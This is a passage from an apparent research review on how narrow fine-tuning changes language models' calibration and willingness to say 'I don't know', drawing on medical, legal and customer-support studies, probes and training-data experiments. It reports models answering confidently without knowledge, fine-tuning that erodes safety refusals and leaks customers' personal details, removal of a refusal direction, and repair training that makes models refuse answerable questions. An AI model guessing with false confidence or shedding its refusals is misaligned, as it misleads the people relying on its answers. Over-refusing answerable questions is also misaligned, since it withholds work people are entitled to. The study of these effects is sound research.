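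Keng and Sun plot both models' confidence against their accuracy but don't give ECE figures. On both tasks, the general model was better calibrated, while the medical model was overconfident, especially when its confidence was high. This is risky in a hospital, where staff are most likely to trust high-confidence answers.

At least some of this seems to come from a bias towards one answer rather than lost knowledge. The researchers adjusted how much each of the model's 1,056 components contributed to the final answer and changed nothing else. With adjustments learned from 1,200 examples, the medical model scored 56.1% on the jargon task, which closed about half of the gap. The main change was that it became less likely to call a word jargon. The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's score, because that model had less bias to correct.

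This is good evidence that a medical model can be more overconfident than its general counterpart on medical text. But neither task offered an "I don't know" option, so the study can't show whether the medical model abstains less. It also covers only one pair of models, and UltraMedical's training differed from the general model's in more than subject matter. The researchers tried to fine-tune a medical model under controlled conditions, but the results weren't reliable enough to use.

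### Comparisons between unrelated models

Other studies compare medical models with general ones from different families, and their results point both ways.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models 1,179 questions about medical images and had them state their confidence. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, had an average ECE of 44.28%, against 27.68% for Molmo, a general model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on domain-specific data may harm calibration. Yet the full results don't fit this neatly:

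| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.70% | 0.56 |
| Molmo | General | 27.68% | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 0.50 |

The model with the lowest ECE is also medical. Its developers used reinforcement learning, so the training method might matter more than the subject, but this is only a guess because there is just one model of each kind. LLaVA-NeXT is a fairer comparison for LLaVA-Med than Molmo is, because LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-Med both use a Mistral language model with 7 billion parameters. Comparing these two reduces the gap in ECE from about 17 points to 12, although LLaVA-Med was not fine-tuned from LLaVA-NeXT.

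The AUROC figures are more worrying than the differences in ECE. All four models had an AUROC close to 0.5, so their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, whether or not they had medical training. Du and colleagues also challenged each answer and had a second language model revise the confidence. This lowered LLaVA-Med's ECE to 26.22%, but raised its AUROC only to 0.55.

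*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) seems to favor medical models. Li, Wang and colleagues asked models to judge simple medical statements, such as whether a drug is unsafe for people with a certain condition. The medical models Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B got 82% and 83% right, about the same as OpenAI's models. They also looked better calibrated than the small general models in the study. When MeLLaMA's confidence was above 50%, it matched the model's accuracy fairly well, though Meditron was often overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%.

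Again, the general models were not the right comparison for judging the effect of medical training. The paper shows calibration curves for four of them alongside the medical models, and three of those four have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Meditron and MeLLaMA are larger and are built on Llama 2, which the researchers didn't test. Meditron's developers also relied heavily on continued pretraining, which uses the cross-entropy loss that tends to produce calibration. The result could therefore reflect size or the type of training as easily as medical knowledge.

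Differences in age can also make medical training look more harmful than it is. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that older models, including medical ones, were often poor at resisting hallucination on a medical test, while newer general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually did well. That result could help a hospital choose between an old medical model and a new general one. But it doesn't show that medical training made the older models worse, because they might have done just as badly without it.

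### When a medical exam offers "abstain"

None of these studies of medical models gave the model a clear chance to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models that chance with MedAbstain, a test built from two sets of medical exam questions. They added an explicit option to abstain at a random position among the answers. They also had GPT-4.1-mini make a second version of each question by removing the fact that mattered most for the answer.

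The table shows results for some of the general models on MedQA, one of the sets, without worked examples or written reasoning. The accuracy figures are for the complete questions.

| | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed | Accuracy without abstain option | Accuracy with abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4% | 71% | 69% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 69% | 67% |
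| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 13% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% | 54% | 38% |

Llama and Phi-4 rarely used the option to abstain, even when the key fact was missing. Qwen2.5-7B used it often, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 points when the fact was missing. On complete questions, the option lowered its accuracy by 16 points, so many of its abstentions replaced right answers.

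The prompt may have reduced abstention because it told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, which is nearly an instruction to guess. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect on abstention overall, and turning on the Qwen models' thinking mode tended to reduce it slightly.

Removing a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable, so the team asked human annotators to judge a sample of 49 altered questions. The annotators thought a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family abstained on 5 of those 38, a recall of 13%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The models also abstained on two questions that the annotators considered answerable, so precision was 71%.

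Machcha and colleagues also report that offering an abstain option increases models' uncertainty more than removing the key fact does. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses a model's probabilities to build a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. But adding an option can enlarge the set even when the model is no less certain about the original answers. For example, if a model can't rule out any of five answers, its set has five members, and it may have six after the team adds "abstain". Part of the reported increase could therefore come from having one more option to include.

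The results for OpenAI's models are also hard to trust. All four have a recorded abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition. That might be real, but several of their other scores are identical to four decimal places for complete and altered questions, which suggests a mistake in the data.

MedAbstain's results allow one comparison between a medical model and a general one from the same family, Google's MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B, although the paper doesn't discuss them as a pair. MedGemma abstained less in all 15 conditions with figures for both. In the setting used for the table above, it abstained on 0.6% of complete questions and 1.0% of altered ones, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% for Gemma.

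MedGemma also knew more, so we would expect it to abstain somewhat less. On the altered questions, it got 41% right and 58% wrong, while Gemma got 32% right and 66% wrong. When MedGemma didn't get the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 98% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemma. Gemma almost never abstained on this test, so medical training could hardly have reduced abstention much.

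### Law, finance and customer support

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), the legal study that people usually cite, tested general models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on questions about court cases. Dahl and colleagues found that these models invent legal facts, but they didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show whether a legal version would do so more or less often. Heimann and Jacob's legal fine-tuning experiment comes closer because it tracked how an existing behavior eroded during training, but that behavior was safety refusal, not willingness to say "I don't know".

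None of the comparisons above involves a model specialised in finance. Results from medicine may not carry over to finance, because answering an exam question about a disease is a different task from, for example, giving a figure from a company's accounts.

One study compares customer-support models directly before and after fine-tuning, but it again concerns safety refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. Before training, the models gave strong refusals to an average of 42.6% of adversarial prompts. Afterwards, the average was below 10%, even though the domain was harmless. The damage was worst when the training messages still contained customers' personal details, which the models sometimes leaked in their replies.

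The drop is large, but safety refusals are a weak guide to abstention. Another of Choudhari and Singh's results may be more relevant. When they asked the fine-tuned models philosophical questions, the replies often drifted back to the domain of the training data. A support assistant that treats every question as a booking question may also fail to detect questions outside its knowledge, but testing that would require questions it can't answer.

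## What in the training data teaches a model to guess?

In the invented contracts, encyclopedia questions and medical exams used in these fine-tuning experiments, nearly every question comes with a definite answer. A company's own data are probably similar, because people tend to record the answers they found and not the questions they couldn't answer. Fine-tuning on such data trains a model to answer, with almost no examples of saying "I don't know" for it to imitate.

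This explains a general fall in abstention, but not why training on invented contracts eliminated it while training on HotpotQA left some of it. The difference seems to depend on whether the model already knew the answers.

### Moving the threshold

A simple model shows how much abstention can disappear without any change in what the assistant can tell apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. Give each question a score $s$ that is higher the more the question looks like one to decline, and let

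$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+b)}}$$

where $b$ is a shift that applies to every question. It starts at 0. Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers it to −4.

| Question | Score $s$ | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could answer it | +5 | 99% | 73% |
| Probably beyond the model | +2.2 | 90% | 14% |
| Borderline | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Familiar | −2.2 | 10% | 0.2% |

The questions are in the same order before and after, and adding 4 back would restore every rate in the table. The model still abstains fairly often on the questions most obviously beyond it, but it now answers most of those that were only probably beyond it. Similarly, the Llama model fine-tuned on HotpotQA kept more of its abstention on questions nobody can answer than on questions about invented concepts.

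The same illustration suggests that training examples do the most damage when they answer questions that are unfamiliar to the assistant. Let $p$ be the current probability of abstaining on a training question. If the example gives an answer, the loss from failing to answer is $-\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $b$ is $p$. A question the assistant would decline 90% of the time therefore pushes $b$ down 90 times as hard as one it would decline 1% of the time. Answers to familiar questions have little effect because the assistant was going to answer anyway.

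An example whose answer is an abstention pushes $b$ up with strength $1-p$. The two forces balance when the average probability of abstaining on the training questions equals the share of examples whose answers are abstentions. If the training data contains no abstentions, $b$ keeps falling for as long as training continues, though more and more slowly.

The models that Shen and colleagues trained on contracts stopped declining questions about both contracts and imaginary sports. Training can change much more than one number in a real network, so the models could in principle have learned to stop declining only the questions about contracts.

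### What a model says when it has nothing to go on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the role of unfamiliar questions directly. They start from the observation that a model can reduce its training loss even on questions it has no way of answering. It can learn what kind of answer such questions usually get. The best it can do without using the question at all is

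$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In SFT, this "blind guess" is just the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. If 90% of those say "I don't know", so does the blind guess, 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

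Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly over all four letters. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

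The team then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and measured unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers the pretrained model got wrong. They compared three versions of the training data:

- Every question had its correct answer. The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the answer. The model said "I don't know" more and more often.
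- The same number of "I don't know" answers fell on questions at random. The model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

The number of abstentions in a dataset may determine how often a model abstains overall, but the third version shows that the model learns when to abstain only if the abstentions are paired with questions it can't answer.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when a right answer earned a reward of 2 and anything else, including abstaining, earned −3. When abstaining earned 0, they abstained on such questions.

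One of Shen and colleagues' models answered a "when" question with just "16." This also fits the blind guess, since bare values were common answers in the contract data. However, Kang and colleagues started with a pretrained model rather than an assistant, so they showed how fine-tuning sets a default answer, not how it overwrites an existing one.

*Stick to What You Know* tests this on ordinary instructions, where a single answer can contain many facts. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3-4B three times on the same prompts, always with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. They varied only which factual claims the answers kept. When the answers contained only facts the pretrained model could recall, the fine-tuned model refused to describe 214 of 500 people. It refused 13 when the pretrained model could not recall half of the claims, and 4 when it could not recall any. For the 500 other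 subjects, refusals fell from 97 to 45 to 22.

About 15% of the examples were refusals in every run, so a lack of refusals can't explain the drop. In the first run, the only examples a model could imitate when it lacked the facts were refusals, while the other two runs also included many confident answers built on facts it lacked. The experiment covers only one small model. The average number of claims per answer also fell across the three runs, from 16.5 to 12.6, but that change seems too small to explain a drop from 214 to 13.

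### Rewriting 2.5% of the answers

If unfamiliar questions with definite answers teach a model to guess, changing those answers should work better than removing the examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the study that moved abstention up and down by changing a few responses, made this comparison. It used 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 instruction data and chose 1,600 to change with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would shift if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

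$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability the model gives to suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ describes the curvature of the whole training loss. If the value is positive, giving the example more weight should increase abstention.

One example with a positive score is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a reply declining to give one. Another, with a negative score, is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by a long comparison of the two.

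The table shows abstention recall after training, with 1,600 responses replaced by varied admissions of ignorance in every column but the first.

| | No change | Random examples | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the chosen examples raised recall by 7 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 5 for random ones. Precision fell by 1 to 11 points, so some of the new abstentions were mistakes. The effect generally grew as the team rewrote 1.25%, 2.5% and 5% of the data. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect, and sometimes moved abstention the wrong way.

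One reason follows from the threshold illustration. Suppose the model currently abstains on a question 2% of the time. Deleting a training example that answers the question removes a downward push of 0.02 on abstention. Rewriting the example as an abstention also adds an upward push of 0.98, so the total change is 1, which is 50 times as large.

The experiment is not fully symmetrical, because the researchers reduced abstention by replacing responses with one of 20 stock phrases, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request", which don't answer anything. The result shows how easily a model can learn eager compliance, but it's only indirect evidence about the effect of the definite, factual answers in a company's data. The experiment also used pretrained models in a broad first round of SFT, rather than finished assistants learning a narrow subject.

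The gains were largest on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the same kinds the researchers had mostly used to choose the examples. On questions with missing context, rewriting the chosen examples worked no better than rewriting random ones, and often worse. Training a medical assistant on a few chosen examples that admit ignorance about unknowable things may therefore do little to help it notice a missing body weight.

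### Unknown facts also damage known ones

Training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it wrong about things it used to know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this in PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, using questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is.

The researchers first sorted the questions by whether the model could answer them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, recording the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the question as unknown. One such question was "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana and Texas. They classed 36% of the questions as unknown.

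The team then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on the same amount of data from a single category. They tested each copy on new questions twice, first when it performed best on separate development questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, and again after 50 passes, when it had memorized that data.

| Top answer before training | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, best point | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
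|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never right, but some samples were | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over questions it could not previously answer, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had been most reliable on. Questions it had answered correctly only some of the time made better training data than questions it had always answered correctly, because they improved its answers to other questions it sometimes got wrong.

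The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples from mixed datasets made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained without them did clearly better. A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

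$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that type that the model has learned so far. In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. The actual model's accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage extended to seven kinds of fact that weren't in the training data, though it was smaller for these, with a coefficient of −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

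Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of test questions at its best point in training and 56% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of the answers it gave were correct both times. So once the model no longer had to learn the answers to unfamiliar questions, training on those questions did not visibly reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered. But it answered fewer questions, and the share of all test questions it got right was about 36%, compared with 43% before the change.

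### Why the damage spreads

Gekhman and colleagues attributed the wider damage to a learned habit of answering without the relevant knowledge. Lost abstention has a similar explanation, but two later studies suggest that wrong answers about known facts have a different cause.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* used invented people with four facts each: birth year, death year, university and major. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about some of these people, so they could be sure which facts it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on all four kinds of fact, but for one kind they used people who weren't in the earlier training. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people from the earlier training.

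Mixing in familiar facts of the same kind protected the model considerably. When half of the questions about majors were unfamiliar, the model did better if the familiar half stayed in the data than if the researchers removed it. This could matter to a company adding a product line, since it may have no familiar facts of some kinds to mix in.

The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the wording around it. Errors spread mainly to questions that shared wording with the unfamiliar examples, and less to questions that shared their meaning.

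*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested the habit explanation with two kinds of invented fact. Some were about realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city that the training data placed in Greece, and others were about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If a habit of answering without knowledge were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm. But facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them, while facts about realistic names caused much more, and the forgetting grew sharply as their number rose. The paper concludes that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations inside the model.

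One study emphasizes similarity in the wording of the question, and the other emphasizes similarity in the names. These explanations can both be true, and both make it less likely that a general habit is the main cause of forgetting.

The two studies don't rule out such a habit as the cause of lost abstention, because both measured wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. The contracts in Shen and colleagues' data even suggest a cause other than interference. Their companies had names like "Kbyymf SA", which are closer to random identifiers than to real names, so interference should have been mild, yet abstention fell to zero. A model apparently could keep most of its old facts and still stop saying "I don't know" about facts it lacks, although nobody has measured both in the same experiment.

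### The case against familiar data

Known facts, which seemed safe in the evidence so far, can harm calibration more than unknown ones, according to *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an assistant, on six equal-sized mixtures of multiple-choice science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset. The share of known questions rose from zero to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The model's calibration worsened as that share increased, and 20% was enough to do harm.

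When models were trained on data they already knew, their accuracy on the test questions stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but their confidence kept rising. The models already had the answers, so they could reduce the loss further only by giving those answers higher probabilities. When models were trained on unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together.

By step 600, the model trained on known data averaged more than 85% confidence in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data, so its confidence was less useful for identifying mistakes.

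Wang and colleagues also found the effect on calibration with mathematics questions, with medical questions that had no answer options, in three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. In the mixture experiments, however, they compared fine-tuned models with one another. The results therefore show that unknown data were better for calibration than known data, but not necessarily that training on unknown data improved the original assistant's calibration.

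### Do the findings conflict?

The findings of Gekhman and colleagues and those of Wang and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because one set concerns accuracy and the other calibration. Suppose one fine-tuned model is right 80% of the time with 95% confidence, and another is right 70% of the time with 72% confidence. The second makes more mistakes, as Gekhman and colleagues would expect after long training on unknown facts. It is also much better calibrated, as Wang and colleagues would expect, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of 2 points instead of 15.

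There is still some disagreement about whether training on unknown facts lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no regular decline as the share of unknown data rose, and accuracy improved when they deleted known examples from ordinary datasets. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement, since unknown facts did little harm to PaLM 2-S until late in training. The type of question probably matters too, because learning the answer to one science question can help a model answer another, while learning where a place called Benedict is doesn't help it locate other places.

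On a multiple-choice test, "unknown" may also mean that the model firmly prefers a wrong option. A model that guessed at random among four options would fail ten times in a row only about 6% of the time, so one that never picks the right option is probably not guessing. Training on such questions corrects misplaced confidence, which should help calibration. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the medical questions without options gave the same result.

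Neither study let its models abstain in the main experiments, so the best evidence about abstention comes from Kang and colleagues and from *Stick to What You Know*. Both suggest that training examples teach guessing most when they give definite answers about facts the model doesn't know. Filtering out these examples should protect both accuracy and abstention, but it would leave the known examples, which inflated confidence most. Removing some of those isn't a dependable remedy either. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science dataset but got worse on OpenBookQA. They then developed CogCalib, a training method that restrains confidence only on examples the model already knows.

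Unknown data seem to do the most to stop a model from saying "I don't know", yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment they left the model with the more informative confidence. A model that has learned to guess at everything might therefore still assign noticeably lower probabilities to its guesses than to answers it knows.

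## Does the model lose track of what it does not know, or only stop saying so?

A model that has stopped abstaining may still process questions it can't answer differently from those it can, but answer both anyway. Or fine-tuning may have erased the difference, so that the model processes a question about a contract it has never seen the same way as one about a familiar fact. The replies would be equally confident in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while producing a reply.

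Two studies have done this after narrow fine-tuning, with conflicting results. Shen and colleagues found that questions the model knew the answers to merged with those it didn't, while Shi and colleagues, who fine-tuned assistants on HotpotQA and medical exam questions, found that the two groups stayed as distinct as before.

### A plot in which known and unknown merge

Llama3-8B represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. Shen and colleagues took the final layer's list for the last token of each question and plotted these lists using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The plot shows only the first few directions and leaves out variation in the others. The team found the directions using only its 187 questions about made-up things.

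In the original assistant, questions about common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, were clearly separate from questions about the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, questions about common facts, the newly learned contracts and the authors it had not been trained on all overlapped. LoRA had a similar effect.

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves activations too far from where they were when the model abstained. They support this with a bound. Let $h_\theta(Q)$ be the final activation for question $Q$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns it into scores for the next token. Let $S$ be any smooth measure, from 0 to 1, of how strongly those scores favor abstaining, and let $\mathrm{EA}$ be its average over questions that call for abstention. If $L_S$ limits how fast $S$ can change, then

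$$|\mathrm{EA}(\theta)-\mathrm{EA}(\theta_0)| \le L_S\,\|W_U\|\;\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\|$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. Suppose $L_S\|W_U\|$ is 0.5. If activations move by 0.2 on average, the abstention score can change by at most 0.1. If they move by 4, the limit is 2, which tells us nothing because the score can't change by more than 1.

So abstention can't fall far unless activations move far, but a large move doesn't necessarily reduce abstention. If fine-tuning moved every activation by the same large amount in the same direction, the activations for known and unknown questions would be as far apart as before. Shen and colleagues call this bound modest.

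The bound also can't be used to distinguish lost knowledge from lost expression, and neither can a plot of the final layer. The network turns the final activation at the last token directly into the first word of the reply. The original assistant started its replies with something like "I apologize" for one group of questions and with an answer for the other, so the activations had to differ. In a copy that starts every reply with an answer, they no longer have to differ, whatever the earlier layers contain. Shen and colleagues also plotted the earlier layers, but with the same kind of projection.

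### Classifiers that still tell them apart

Shi and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activation $h$ from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples without changing the language model. If the probe works on new questions, that layer contained the information in a form a weighted sum can extract.

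Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, then used FalseQA to train probes on the fine-tuned model to separate answerable questions from those with a false premise. The probes had a high AUROC at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also did well when applied to the fine-tuned one without retraining, and results were similar after full fine-tuning. The new probes might have found a signal that fine-tuning created, but the old ones work only if the original signal is still in roughly the same place. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its self-knowledge but loses the ability to express it.

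Other research makes this plausible. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to a chat version and a reasoning version of each. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. Activations can evidently change a lot while the two kinds of request remain separable.

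The threshold held up less well. On a second test, the pretrained models' probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. In the reasoning versions, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%, although their AUROC had changed little. This resembles the earlier illustration, in which the order of the questions stays the same but the cutoff shifts, though these probes detect harm and not missing knowledge.

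*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found a similar split between what a model represents and what it does. A probe trained on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones, when applied to Meta's assistant version, performed within 4 percentage points of a probe trained on the assistant itself. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the pretrained model's refusal direction from the assistant left them at 95%. Post-training had kept the representation of truth and changed the mechanism for refusing. But this was broad post-training that taught a model to refuse, and narrow training that removes abstention may not work the same way.

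### How both findings could be true

A plot can hide a difference that a probe would find. Suppose an activation had only three numbers. Familiar questions give (5, 5, 1), (5, −5, 1), (−5, 5, 1) and (−5, −5, 1), and unfamiliar questions give the same values with −1 in the last place. Principal component analysis on the unfamiliar questions alone would keep the first two numbers and drop the third, because the third never varies among them. The two groups would then coincide on the plot, but a probe could separate them perfectly using only the third number.

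Shen and colleagues also derived their directions only from questions the model couldn't answer. The directions therefore capture how those questions differ from one another, but not necessarily how they differ from questions about familiar facts. The gap between the two kinds of question did appear along these directions before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed something, but it may only have moved the gap to other directions.

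The studies also used different questions and different training. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the model still declined about half of FalseQA's unanswerable questions, so the probe results come from a kind of question that it still sometimes declined. Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned copy never abstained, and the questions that merged in their plot were about people it had no record of.

Memorizing contracts may affect such questions differently from how HotpotQA affects false premises. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that he was born there, and internally this error looks much like correct recall. If asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, the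 model has nothing to recall, and its guess looks different. In Llama-3, detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors like the Johnston guess, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors like the Obama one.

A model that has learned hundreds of contract terms word for word might also try to recall the answer when asked about an unfamiliar contract. The earlier experiment on invented people is some evidence for this, since training on unknown facts made the model rely less on the person's name. If so, the merging would be real for questions that resemble the training data, but the signal for false premises could survive. Nobody seems to have tested this.

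### Are the probes only detecting the wording?

The question "Why is the sun cold?" combines words that rarely appear together, so a probe might flag it from the wording alone, without any information about what the model knows. That probe would still work after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model receives the same words. The usual check is to train a separate classifier on the words alone, but Shi and colleagues don't include it in their argument.

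Comparing probes with a classifier based on word counts can completely change the result. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using probes trained on six open models. Word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware and KUQ, two of the honesty benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used. The answerable and unanswerable questions in these sets come from different sources and are written differently. On closely matched pairs of mathematics problems, where one version had been edited to make it unanswerable, word counts scored 0.24, worse than chance, but the probes still did well.

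Wording didn't fully explain the probes' scores even on SelfAware. When the team removed everything in the activations that word counts could predict, the probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92. The team didn't test FalseQA, so we can't tell how much of Shi and colleagues' result would remain after the same correction.

Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question works on another. Probes carried over well between two sets of mathematics problems (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets in which a passage lacked the answer (0.77 to 0.90). But probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance on the matched mathematics problems (0.46 to 0.57). Other analyses removed some of that gap, so the team leaves open whether models represent the two kinds of question separately. Until that is settled, success on false premises is weak evidence about invented authors.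 None of the six datasets covers facts that exist but that the model never learned, which is the case that matters most to a company.

### What 60 training steps can show

Shi and colleagues also point to how quickly abstention comes back. When they trained the fine-tuned model on examples that included "I don't know" answers, its honesty score recovered substantially after only 60 weight updates. They reason that relearning should have taken longer if the model had lost its self-knowledge.

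But a model can also quickly learn to refuse more questions of every kind. The table compares the model's results on FalseQA after fine-tuning on HotpotQA with its results after the full round of repair training on 5,000 examples. The last two rows are estimates from the earlier formula.

| | After HotpotQA | After repair training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 56.5% | 68.6% |
| Difference in refusal rates | 23.3 points | 20.9 points |
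| Refused, unanswerable questions | 50% | 86% |
| Refused, answerable questions | 26% | 65% |

F1 improved by 12 points, but the model became slightly worse at choosing which questions to refuse. Across all five benchmarks, F1 rose by 19 points on average, while the difference in refusal rates rose by only 2. The difference rose much more on one benchmark, from 17 to 32 points, where search questions were altered to include invented concepts. But the training seems mostly to have moved the model's threshold for refusing, which is easy to do whether or not the model kept a good internal signal of what it does not know.

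Training can also teach a model to report its confidence usefully when it couldn't before. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, or almost none, before training and 0.73 after they were trained to predict their accuracy. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first came from asking the model and the second from a probe. The training may also have drawn on signals the models already had. Still, a model can learn this ability for the first time, so relearning it quickly after fine-tuning doesn't prove that any of it survived.

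### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives a more direct view of whether they recognize what they do not know. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge see this reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. But precision fell, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they should have answered. This was worst in models such as s1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticize their own work. Some of the doubt is therefore habit, and the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

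Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models partway through unanswerable mathematics problems and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the failures where a reply ran to 10,000 tokens without a conclusion, the model could give a correct "I don't know" at one of the interruptions. The same was true of a smaller but notable share of the replies that ended in a made-up answer. When asked what was wrong with a problem, the models could often explain it, but the wording of the request revealed that something was wrong.

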